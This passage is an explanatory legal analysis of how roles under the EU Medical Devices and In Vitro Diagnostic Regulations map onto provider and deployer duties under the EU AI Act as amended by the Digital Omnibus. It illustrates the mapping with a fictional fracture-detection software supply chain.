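# How the roles in EU medical device law correspond to provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

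## When a medical device is also a high-risk AI system

Software that reads an X-ray and marks a suspected fracture is a medical device under European Union law. If it uses machine learning, it is also an AI system, so two sets of rules cover it. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) governs devices in general, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) governs tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems in every sector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026.

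The device regulations and the AI Act are product laws that assign duties to roles in a supply chain. They do so because a product passes through several hands before anyone uses it, and the company that designed it may be outside the EU, where European inspectors cannot visit. Each party also controls something different: the maker controls the design, the importer controls what enters the EU market, and the hospital controls how its staff use the product. The device regulations define the roles of manufacturer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. The AI Act also has representatives, importers and distributors, but it calls the party at the head of the chain the provider, and it adds the deployer, who uses the system professionally.

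Four terms used in both laws determine when these duties begin and which product they apply to. *Placing on the market* is the first supply of a product on the EU market, so later resales do not count. *Putting into service* is supplying a product, or making it available, for its first use in the EU. The *intended purpose* is the use that the manufacturer or provider declares for the product in places such as the instructions and sales material, so a company's own wording partly determines its legal position. A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess, before sale, whether products meet EU requirements.

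A fictional company in Seoul makes fracture-detection software and sells it under its own name. A firm in Dublin acts as its authorised representative in the EU. An importer in Rotterdam brings the software onto the EU market, a distributor in Munich resells it, and radiologists at a hospital in Lyon use it on their patients' X-rays. The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. This software is in class IIa, the lowest class for software that informs a diagnosis.

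### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR. Second, that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, which for medical devices means that a notified body must be involved.

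The Seoul software meets both conditions because it is itself a device and, as a class IIa device, cannot go on sale without a notified body's certificate.

The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar ends no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, thinks this could take purely ancillary AI features out of the high-risk category. That helps the maker of a scanner with a built-in convenience feature, but it does not seem to help the Seoul company, because software that is a device in its own right meets the product condition without being a component of anything.

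The handiest guide to which devices qualify is a set of frequently asked questions from June 2025, the MDCG FAQ. MDCG (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group, endorsed it together with the Artificial Intelligence Board, and representatives of all member states sit on both. Its table of device classes comes to this:

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
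| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, similar risks) | Yes, except non-invasive ones in class I | Yes, with the same exception |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
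| In-house devices, which a health institution makes and uses itself | No | No |

Most medical AI is in class IIa or above under the MDR, or class B or above under the IVDR, so it is usually high-risk under the AI Act. A device's class determines whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, but high-risk status does not raise the device's class.

The FAQ is not legally binding. According to its disclaimer, it is not a Commission document and cannot be taken as the Commission's official position, and only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. This hardly matters for the class table, since each row follows almost directly from Article 6(1) and the device rules. It matters more where the MDCG had to choose between two readings, as it did with the grace period.

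A device with a "no" in the table could still be high-risk under Article 6(2), even if it needs no notified body. That article covers AI systems whose use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. Where a device is high-risk under both Article 6(2) and the device route, the MDCG considers that the device route alone should prevail. The Omnibus has since written part of this into Article 43(3), under which the provider of such a system follows the assessment procedure of the device law.

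For a device that is not high-risk by either route, a short list of AI Act duties remains:

- Article 5 bans certain practices outright.
- Article 50 requires transparency, for example telling people that they are dealing with an AI system where this is not obvious, and marking synthetic content.
- Article 4 deals with AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers must take measures to support the literacy of their staff, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

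None of these depends on the device's class, and all of them already apply. The manufacturer's duties under the MDR or IVDR also continue to apply in full.

### Dates and the grace period

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under Article 113, as amended, they apply from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), and from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The original date for devices was 2 August 2027, which is the date in the MDCG FAQ. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. Article 113 sets no separate date for a triage device that is high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. On the MDCG's view that Article 6(1) prevails, the date would be August 2028, but a cautious provider might prepare for December 2027.

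The postponement covers the duties of representatives, importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers. So until August 2028 the firms in Dublin, Rotterdam and Munich have their full duties under the MDR and no high-risk duties under the AI Act.

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the date of application, the Act applies to its operators (providers, deployers and others in the supply chain) only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. It is unclear whether a public hospital such as the one in Lyon is a public authority for this purpose, because the Act does not define the term.

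The MDCG and Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus differ on what has to be on the market before the date. Suppose the Seoul company sells its first EU licence in 2027 and the Lyon hospital buys one in 2029 for the same unchanged version. The MDCG counted each individual product, following the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law. On that count, Lyon's copy reaches the market too late and the high-risk duties apply to it. Recital 39 counts from the first unit of a type and model, so the 2027 sale also covers Lyon's copy and every later one, without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same.

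The recital is the better guide, though it does not fully settle the question. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not operative rules, and Article 111(2) itself does not mention types or models. Everywhere else in EU product law, placing on the market refers to the individual product. But the recital addresses this very paragraph, is more recent than the FAQ, and comes from the legislature, whereas the FAQ is guidance without legal force. A court therefore seems unlikely to prefer the FAQ's reading.

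"Significant changes" may be the more troublesome term for software. A hip implant's design can stay the same for ten years, but the maker of a fracture detector will want to retrain it on new images or extend it to new bones. Any such change that is significant ends the grace period and triggers the full set of duties, including conformity assessment.

### Whether devices stay under the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections, and the section that covers medical devices determines whether the Act's roles matter for them. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly all of the Act, and the EU writes AI requirements into the product law instead.

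The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, a compromise that Parliament and the Council of member state governments reached on 7 May 2026. Parliament had wanted devices in Section B as well, but the Council had not.

In return, device makers got a new Article 2(13), which allows limits on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers given to it by the legislature) by 2 August 2027, specifying which systems and duties the limits cover. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three, so an act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028.

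The range of articles includes the rules on authorised representatives (Article 22), importers (Article 23), distributors (Article 24) and changes of provider (Article 25). The MDR has its own rules for each of these situations, so the AI Act rules are plausible candidates for trimming. The range does not include Article 26, on deployers, so the Commission could use this power to relieve the firms in Dublin, Rotterdam and Munich of some AI Act duties, but not the hospital in Lyon.

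On 16 December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a general revision of the MDR and IVDR that would go much further. It followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients, according to a summary by Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of Parliament's research service. Among other changes, the proposal would move both device regulations to Section B. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* that the high-risk chapter of the AI Act would then no longer apply directly to devices, that the Commission would have to set AI requirements within the device regulations, taking that chapter into account, and that devices would undergo only the device law's conformity assessment.

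Nearly all the AI Act's roles would then disappear for high-risk devices. The Seoul company would be a manufacturer, and the hospital would have no deployer duties unless the new device rules created some. The EU's approach to machinery suggests what it might carry over. The Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect in machinery law the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The list omits the articles on representatives, importers, distributors and deployers.

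The case for the move comes mainly from industry. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association's response to the May deal, argues that the MDR and IVDR are already rigorous, and that a second layer of obligations adds complexity and paperwork and may slow patients' access to new technology without improving safety. The association denies that it wants weaker rules. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it praised Parliament's position on the Omnibus for keeping human oversight, data governance, logging and the other safeguards, while leaving the checks to the specialised notified bodies that already assess devices.

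This complaint is partly overstated. Even in Section A, a device goes through one conformity assessment procedure, the device law's own, and the manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documentation and a single quality management system. But the manufacturer still has to satisfy two sets of requirements, and the notified bodies that assess devices must apply for a further designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Device makers have reason to be nervous about this extra step because they have already had long waits for notified bodies under the MDR.

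On the other side, the European Parliament and Council state in recital 37 of the Omnibus that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and complements product laws without duplicating them. The MDCG likewise observed that the device regulations do not explicitly address such risks. The most vocal opponent has been TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, which warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) of a "Sektor-Exit", a departure of the whole device sector from the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. Its members include notified bodies, so it has a commercial interest in testing, just as MedTech Europe's members have one in lighter rules.

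If the Commission copied the AI Act's technical requirements into the device regulations faithfully and on time, patients would lose little protection on the product side, and MedTech Europe would be largely right. Hospitals' duties are harder to preserve this way, because the device regulations have no role that matches the deployer.

As of early December 2026, the proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, which largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. After the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the move to Section B survived in some form. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December.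 Parliament must then agree on a common text with the Council, which insisted on Section A in May.

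## The manufacturer and the provider

As long as medical devices stay in Section A, the Seoul company is both a manufacturer and a provider, because it writes its own software and sells it under its own name. Many device makers buy their AI from another firm, though, which makes it harder to tell who the provider is.

### The two definitions

Article 2(30) of the MDR defines a manufacturer as whoever makes or fully refurbishes a device, or has this done, and markets it under its own name. Article 2(23) of the IVDR uses the same definition for in vitro tests. Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus did not change this definition.

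| Element | Manufacturer (MDR and IVDR) | Provider (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A natural or legal person | The same, or a public authority, agency or other body |
| What | A device | An AI system or a general-purpose AI model |
| Making it | Manufactures or fully refurbishes it | Develops it |
| Having it made | Has it designed, manufactured or fully refurbished | Has it developed |
| Supplying it | Markets it | Places it on the market or, for a system, puts it into service |
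| Name | Its own name or trademark | Its own name or trademark |
| Payment | Not part of the definition | With or without payment |

Both definitions require that the company made the product or had it made, and that it supplies the product under its own name. A company that leaves all the programming to a contractor can therefore be both manufacturer and provider, while the contractor is neither. The AI Act's definition explicitly includes free supply, but this makes little difference because free supply also counts as making a device available under the MDR.

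Full refurbishment appears in the MDR's definition of manufacturer but not in the AI Act's definition of provider. It means completely rebuilding a used device, or building a new one from used devices, so that it conforms to the MDR and has a new lifetime. This matters more for scanners than for software, which does not wear out. A firm that rebuilds old CT scanners with built-in AI and sells them under its own name is their manufacturer. However, it neither developed the AI nor had it developed, so it does not meet the definition of provider in Article 3(3). It would usually become the provider instead under Article 25(3), which covers AI built into products, or under the rule on rebranding.

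An organisation can be a provider without selling its AI system, because putting a system into service under Article 3(11) of the AI Act includes supplying it for one's own use. A manufacturer, however, has to market the device. Hospitals that build their own software are the main example of providers that may not be manufacturers, and the MDR has a special regime for them. Another example is a company that reads X-rays remotely for clinics, using software that it wrote and does not supply to others. The company is a provider under the AI Act but does not fit the definition of a manufacturer well. Device law still applies, because under Article 6(2) of the MDR a device must comply if a business uses it to offer diagnosis at a distance to customers in the EU, even if nobody has placed the device on the market.

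The MDCG does not discuss these differences. In the introduction to its FAQ, it asks readers to treat every reference to a manufacturer as a reference to a provider. This shorthand is sensible in a document mainly for makers of AI devices, and it is correct for the Seoul company. It would be too broad as a general rule, because the two definitions can apply to different companies for the same product. None of the FAQ's questions covers a device maker that buys its AI from someone else.

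### Buying the AI from another firm

Suppose the Seoul company buys its fracture-detection model from a firm in Tallinn, builds it into its software and sells the product only under its own brand. The Seoul company is clearly the manufacturer, and it is also the provider. Although it bought the model ready-made rather than having it developed, it developed the system as a whole, including the software that selects the images, sets the threshold for an alert and displays the result. Article 25(4) of the AI Act supports this reading, since it treats a firm whose AI goes into someone else's high-risk system as a third-party supplier.

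The Tallinn firm has no duties of its own under the MDR, which regulates suppliers only through the manufacturer. The Seoul company's quality system must cover how it selects and controls suppliers. If another firm designs or makes the device for the Seoul company, the company must identify that firm in its registration data.

An article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, generalises this result. It argues that the decisive criterion for both roles is who takes responsibility for the final device by marketing it under their brand. That will usually be the device maker, regardless of who developed the AI. The rule is practical because a hospital or an inspector can read the name on a label but cannot see who trained the model. The article predates the Omnibus, but the amendments did not change the provisions it relies on.

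If the Tallinn firm also sells its detector directly to hospitals under its own name, two products contain the same model, and the brand on each identifies that product's manufacturer and provider. The Tallinn firm has both roles for the product it sells under its own name and needs its own notified body certificate for it. The Seoul company has both roles for the other product and cannot rely on the Tallinn firm's certificate to avoid the provider's duties.

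Suppose the Seoul company adds a function that drafts the radiologist's report, using a general-purpose large language model from an American laboratory. Article 3(3) of the AI Act covers models as well as systems, so the laboratory is the provider of the model, and the Seoul company, whose name is on the device, is the provider of the finished AI system. The laboratory's duties come from a separate chapter of the Act, which the Commission enforces, and they apply whatever the device's branding.

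The MDR has no counterpart to the model provider. If a developer does not intend its model for a medical purpose, the model is not a device and the developer is only a supplier under the MDR. It would become a manufacturer only if it marketed the model itself for a medical purpose such as diagnosis.

### AI built into a larger device

Under the current text of Article 25(3), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a product's manufacturer counts as the provider of an AI safety component if the AI either goes on the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name or goes into service under that name after the product is already on the market. The second case would apply if a scanner maker in Turin sold a CT scanner in 2029 and added AI dose control under its own name through an update in 2030.

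Article 25(3) makes the Turin company, which put its name on the scanner and knows how the dose control interacts with everything else in it, responsible for the AI as well. Without this paragraph, the company could argue that it had bought a finished dose-control system and had neither developed it nor had someone else develop it.

Diagnostic AI inside a scanner may also be a safety component, because its failure could endanger health. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft from before the Omnibus, says that failure can include false negatives. A detector that could miss a broken vertebra would therefore seem to qualify.

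The position is less clear if the AI firm also sells the component separately. The recital behind Article 25(3), on the European Commission's *Recital 87* page, covers only AI that does not reach the market independently of the product, and Hogan Lovells describes the rule with the same limit. Article 25(3) itself has no such condition. The article should prevail over the recital, so the Turin company would be the provider of every copy it sells in its scanners under its own name, even if the supplier also sells the component elsewhere. The European Commission's draft fits this reading, because it still treats a system as a component when the same system is also sold independently.

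Hogan Lovells' rule fails when the AI inside the scanner keeps its own brand. If the Turin company sells its scanner with a detector that carries the Tallinn firm's name, the brand on the final device would make the Turin company the provider. But the detector reaches the market under the Tallinn firm's name, so the Tallinn firm would be the provider under Article 3(3). Article 25(3) would not change this, because it applies only when the AI is sold under the scanner maker's name. The Tallinn firm would probably be the provider if the module had its own label, instructions and certificate, but probably not if its name appeared only in a small "powered by" line.

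Article 25(3) covers only safety components, so it does not apply where the software is itself the device. In that case, the Seoul company is already the provider under Article 3(3). The distinction can be unclear when only one module of a large imaging program uses AI, because the program could be considered the device and the module its component. If the same company's name is on both, that company is the provider under either interpretation.

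### The written agreement with suppliers

A provider that buys its AI cannot meet the AI Act's requirements alone. Article 10, for example, requires it to deal with the origin of the training data and to examine them for bias, but only the Tallinn firm knows which X-rays it used. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider and the supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

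The paragraph covers suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The EU added AI models to the list in the Omnibus. Before that, a supplier of a trained model could have disputed whether a model was a "component", but the answer no longer affects whether the paragraph covers that supplier.

This duty falls on the supplier as well as its customer, unlike the MDR's rule on supplier control. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, makes the same point about the Act's reach and adds that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the law. The Tallinn firm, for example, may have started from someone else's model and bought labelled images from a third company. It can then keep its promises to the Seoul company only if those suppliers give it what it needs.

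The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, free of charge. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the office was also planning separate guidance on how the obligations apply to different actors in the chain.

Suppliers are likely to worry about their trade secrets. Article 25(5) preserves the protection of intellectual property and confidential information, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, and the supplier agreement is in paragraph 4. The European Commission's non-binding summary treats the protection as applying to the whole article. Ordinary trade secret law still applies, so the omission may not matter much, but a supplier would be wise to put confidentiality terms in the agreement.

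Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement. The Seoul company therefore needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain an open library for reading image files. But the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. If the company downloads an open language model to draft its reports, it needs a written agreement with the developer, who may not know that the company exists.

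It is unclear how this will work in practice, because the standard licence for an open model permits its use but rarely promises the information or technical access that a provider of a medical device needs. A cautious company would negotiate separate terms or choose a model whose developer offers them. The exclusion does have a rationale, since a general-purpose model may perform most of the finished product's functions, and a device maker has trouble finding the model's flaws from the outside.

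The exemption is less certain for open models with a single task, such as outlining bones. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies that require an agreement but did not add them to the exemption. They are probably still exempt as components, because the exemption covers components "other than general-purpose AI models", and that exception would be pointless if models were not components.

### One file, one quality system, one assessment

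A company that holds both roles does much of the extra work within files and procedures it already has. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation covering both laws' requirements. The Seoul company's MDR file already describes the software's design, its risks and the clinical evidence. For the AI Act, the company must add information such as the origin of the training images, the checks for bias, the automatic logs and how a radiologist can disregard or override a result. Smaller companies may supply the AI Act's part on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

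The single file is compulsory, but the company can choose how far to merge its other compliance work. Article 8(2) lets a provider integrate the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that the device rules already require, though it remains responsible for full compliance with both laws. Article 17(3) allows the same for the quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its design, production and monitoring. The MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to use the flexibility in Article 8(2), and they seem to have little reason not to.

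The two quality systems overlap heavily. The MDR and the AI Act each list thirteen aspects that the system must cover, and both lists include a compliance strategy, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Act's largest addition is data management, from collecting and labelling data to storing and filtering them. The MDR list also has items of its own, such as clinical evaluation, so a company could not replace its MDR system with one built for the AI Act.

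Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI Act's technical requirements as part of the MDR's conformity assessment. The Omnibus made the AI Act's quality system an explicit part of this assessment. According to the MDCG, the MDR's sampling rules still apply. For class IIa devices, the notified body must examine the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each category before issuing a certificate, so a company with several similar products need not have every file examined.

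The AI Act and the MDR set different retention periods for the shared file. The AI Act requires the provider to keep its documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under the MDR, the ten years start when the last device covered by the same declaration of conformity goes on the market, and for implants the period is fifteen years. A company with one file will in practice keep all of it for the longer period. By 1 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties begin for devices, the Commission has to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures.

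These arrangements work best when the manufacturer and the provider are the same company. If the Turin scanner contains a detector under the Tallinn firm's name, Article 11(2) still requires a single set of technical documentation but does not specify which company must write it. The companies would have to settle this by contract and show each other much of their design work. The Turin company could avoid the problem by selling the detector under its own name, but it would then become the detector's provider.

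## Authorised representatives, importers, distributors and hospitals

The firms in Dublin, Rotterdam and Munich are the authorised representative, importer and distributor under both laws. Most of their duties also match, but a firm that relies only on its existing MDR procedures will miss a few that the AI Act adds.

### Authorised representatives

A company outside the EU needs a representative inside it under Article 11 of the MDR, and also under Article 22 of the AI Act if its AI system is high-risk. Both laws require a written mandate and give the representative the same core tasks. The representative checks that the company has drawn up its technical documentation and declaration of conformity (a formal statement that the product meets the law) and completed the right conformity assessment. It also keeps copies for the authorities, answers their requests and cooperates when something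 needs fixing.

The biggest difference is liability. Article 11(5) of the MDR makes the Dublin firm "jointly and severally" liable with the Seoul company for defective devices if that company has not met its duties as manufacturer. A patient harmed by a defect could therefore claim the full amount from the firm in Dublin, which is much easier than suing in South Korea. Article 22 of the AI Act has no such clause, but the MDR rule still applies to the Dublin firm because the fracture detector is a medical device. A firm that represented the Seoul company only under the AI Act would not be covered by the MDR rule, though it might still be liable under general product liability law.

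One firm can hold both mandates. Neither article forbids it, and it is the obvious arrangement, since one technical file serves both laws. But an MDR mandate does not cover the AI Act's tasks automatically. According to Article 22 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the mandate must also empower the Dublin firm to:

- give authorities access to the software's automatic logs, as far as the Seoul company controls them;
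- deal with authorities in addition to the Seoul company, or instead of it, on any question of compliance with the Act;
- register the system in the EU's AI database where the Act requires this, or check the entry if the Seoul company registers it.

Both laws also require the Dublin firm to end its mandate if the Seoul company breaks the rules, and to tell the authorities why. The AI Act sets a lower threshold, since the Dublin firm must act if it "has reason to consider" that there is a breach, whereas the MDR refers to an actual one. A combined contract should therefore settle whether both mandates end together. Either way, the Seoul company cannot supply new customers in the EU until it has a representative under both laws again.

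### Importers and distributors

Under the MDR, an importer is a firm in the EU that places a device from a third country on the EU market. Under the AI Act, an importer places on the market an AI system that bears the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU. The Rotterdam firm meets both definitions, but a firm can meet only one of them when the brand and the product come from different places.

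Suppose a Japanese company has its AI-equipped scanners built in a Czech factory, and its German subsidiary is the first to sell them. The subsidiary is an importer under the AI Act because the scanners carry the name of a company based outside the EU. It does not seem to be an importer under the MDR, because the scanners do not come from a third country. The reverse can happen if the Turin company has its scanners built in Malaysia and a wholesaler in Genoa buys them from the factory for resale. The wholesaler would be an importer under the MDR but only a distributor under the AI Act, because the scanners carry an Italian company's name.

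Under both laws, a distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer (or provider) and the importer, who makes the product available on the market. The MDR's definition applies only "up until the point of putting into service", while the AI Act has no such limit. A dealer who resells scanners that a hospital has already used is therefore not a distributor under the MDR, but could be one under the AI Act if a scanner contains high-risk AI.

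The duties overlap heavily. Importers and distributors must look for the CE marking (the maker's mark of conformity) and the instructions, hold back products that they have reason to think do not comply, and cooperate with authorities. The main differences are these:

| Role | Found in the MDR but not the AI Act | Found in the AI Act but not the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | Liability for defective devices; a regulatory expert always at its disposal; passing on complaints | Access to logs; a mandate to deal with authorities instead of the provider |
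| Importer | Checking the device's registration and identification number; a register of complaints and recalls | Checking that the technical documentation exists; keeping the instructions for ten years |
| Distributor | A register of complaints and recalls; permission to check a sample of devices | Checking that the provider has a quality management system; taking corrective action or making sure that others do |

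The Munich reseller can hardly audit a software company in Seoul to check its quality system. In practice, a copy of the notified body's certificate should be enough, because the notified body's assessment now also covers the quality system required by the AI Act.

The more serious addition is a duty to take corrective action. If the Munich firm learns that software it has already sold does not comply, the MDR requires it to tell the manufacturer, the representative and the importer, and to cooperate. Article 24(4) of the AI Act goes further by requiring the firm to bring the system into conformity, withdraw it or recall it, or ensure that the provider, the importer or another operator does so. A reseller cannot retrain a model, so it will have to stop sales and press the Seoul company for a fix. Their contract should give it the means to do that. Oddly, Article 23 has no matching duty for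 importers, although they are closer to the provider in the supply chain. For devices the gap matters little, because the MDR requires the Rotterdam firm to report problems and help resolve them.

The MDR also has a role for firms that combine CE-marked devices and sell them as a system or procedure pack, and the AI Act has no counterpart to it. Under Article 22 of the MDR, such a firm must state that it checked the devices' mutual compatibility and followed the manufacturers' instructions. Suppose a firm in Lille sells sports clinics a kit with a portable X-ray unit and a tablet running the Seoul software. The MDR treats the firm as an economic operator in its own right. Under the AI Act, it would most likely be a distributor of the software in the kit.

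That works as long as the Lille firm doesn't change the software. The MDR requires the firm's own name on the pack, but the firm would be wise to keep that name off the software, because rebranding can turn a distributor into a provider. If the combination does not fit the devices' original purposes, the MDR treats the pack as a new device and gives the firm the manufacturer's obligations.

### Software used online from Seoul

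The Lyon hospital could instead buy a subscription from the Seoul company's website, upload its X-rays to a server in South Korea and read the results in a browser. It might then not need anyone in Rotterdam or Munich.

Both laws still apply. Under Article 6(1) of the MDR, a device offered online to a customer in the EU must comply with the regulation. The AI Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, and providers in third countries whose systems' output is used in the EU. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system supplied as a remote service can be high-risk. The Seoul company therefore remains manufacturer and provider, and still needs its representative in Dublin.

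But there is probably no importer or distributor. An importer must be in the EU and place the product on the market, and here the Seoul company places it on the market itself, from outside the EU. The hospital is in the EU, but it only uses the software and doesn't supply it to anyone. There might be an importer if the hospital passed access on to partner clinics, or if the Seoul company sold the subscriptions through a French subsidiary.

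So the hospital loses two sets of checks that other companies would have made. Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the hospital's duties, does not require it to check for a CE marking or a declaration of conformity. The hospital should still ask for both, and for the name of the authorised representative, who may be the only party in the EU that an injured patient could sue over a software defect.

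### Why a deployer is not a user

MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explicitly distinguishes a deployer under the AI Act from a user under the MDR. A user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. In Lyon, the user is the radiologist using the software, and the deployer is normally the hospital, which chose the software and decides how its staff work with it.

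The difference matters because the MDR puts no comparable duties on users. They are mainly the people for whom the manufacturer writes the instructions and whose complaints it has to collect. Hospitals have a few specific tasks under the MDR, such as giving patients the card that identifies their implant, but it has no general set of duties for using a device well. Article 26 of the AI Act creates one for high-risk systems. For the Lyon hospital, it comes to this:

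- **Instructions.** The hospital must take measures to ensure that staff follow them. If the detector is only for adults, it needs a way to keep children's X-rays out.
- **Oversight.** It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who dares not overrule the software would not do.
- **Input data.** As far as it controls the images, they must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's purpose.
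- **Monitoring.** It must watch how the software performs and inform the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- **Logs.** It must keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Staff.** It must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a system to which those workers will be subject.

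After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the online case, there is no importer or distributor to inform, and the logs may be on a server in Seoul, in which case Article 19 makes the provider responsible for keeping them.

The two laws also define a serious incident differently. Suppose the software misses a broken vertebra and a second radiologist spots it in time. The MDR's definition includes events that might have led to serious harm, so this could be a serious incident that the manufacturer must report. The AI Act's definition covers only events that lead to harm, so the hospital would not have to report the miss immediately under that Act. The hospital should still tell the Seoul company about it as part of its monitoring.

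An orthopaedist who runs the detector in her own single-doctor practice is both a user under device law, as a healthcare professional using a device, and a deployer under the AI Act, because she uses an AI system under her own authority for professional purposes. Article 26 has no exemption for small practices, so she has to oversee the software herself, keep the logs she controls and report problems. The measures that count as "appropriate" will presumably be simpler than a hospital's.

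By contrast, a patient at home who photographs a mole with a diagnostic app is a user under the MDR, as a lay person, but not a deployer under the AI Act, because the use is personal. The app can still be high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that consumer products are not excluded from Article 6(1), so the app's maker may have all the provider's duties while nobody has the deployer's. Article 14 lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but the maker of a home app has no deployer and will have to build those measures into the app.

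If a hospital gives the app to its patients and its nurses act on the results, the hospital is probably a deployer, but a doctor who only recommends the app probably is not. The Act does not define "under its authority", so cases in between will remain uncertain.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, the deployer can refer to or reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

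The Lyon hospital does not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment for the fracture detector. Article 27 probably covers the hospital, whether it is public or private, because the duty applies to public bodies and to private bodies that provide public services. But the article applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), the Annex III route, and the detector is high-risk only under Article 6(1). For the same reason, Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, does not apply to the detector.

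It is less clear whether emergency triage devices require an impact assessment. Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems, and the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, accept that such systems may also be medical devices. If one needs a notified body, it seems to qualify as high-risk by both routes. The MDCG's view that the device route prevails would then remove the impact assessment, if that view holds for every purpose. But the Commission's draft treats the two routes as running concurrently, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

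The draft's reading is stronger. Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk "in addition to" those under Article 6(1), and nothing in Article 27 exempts devices. The MDCG was answering a narrower question about which conformity assessment procedure applies. Its answer makes sense there, because one product should not go through two procedures, but it does not release a hospital from a duty unrelated to conformity assessment. Neither document is binding, but a hospital that buys a triage device should plan to do the impact assessment and inform its patients.

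### Hospitals that build their own AI

Some hospitals write their own software. If a health institution makes a device and uses it only within its own organisation, Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts the device from the regulation's requirements, except the relevant safety and performance requirements, provided the hospital meets several conditions. The hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must have an appropriate quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its clinical use. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.

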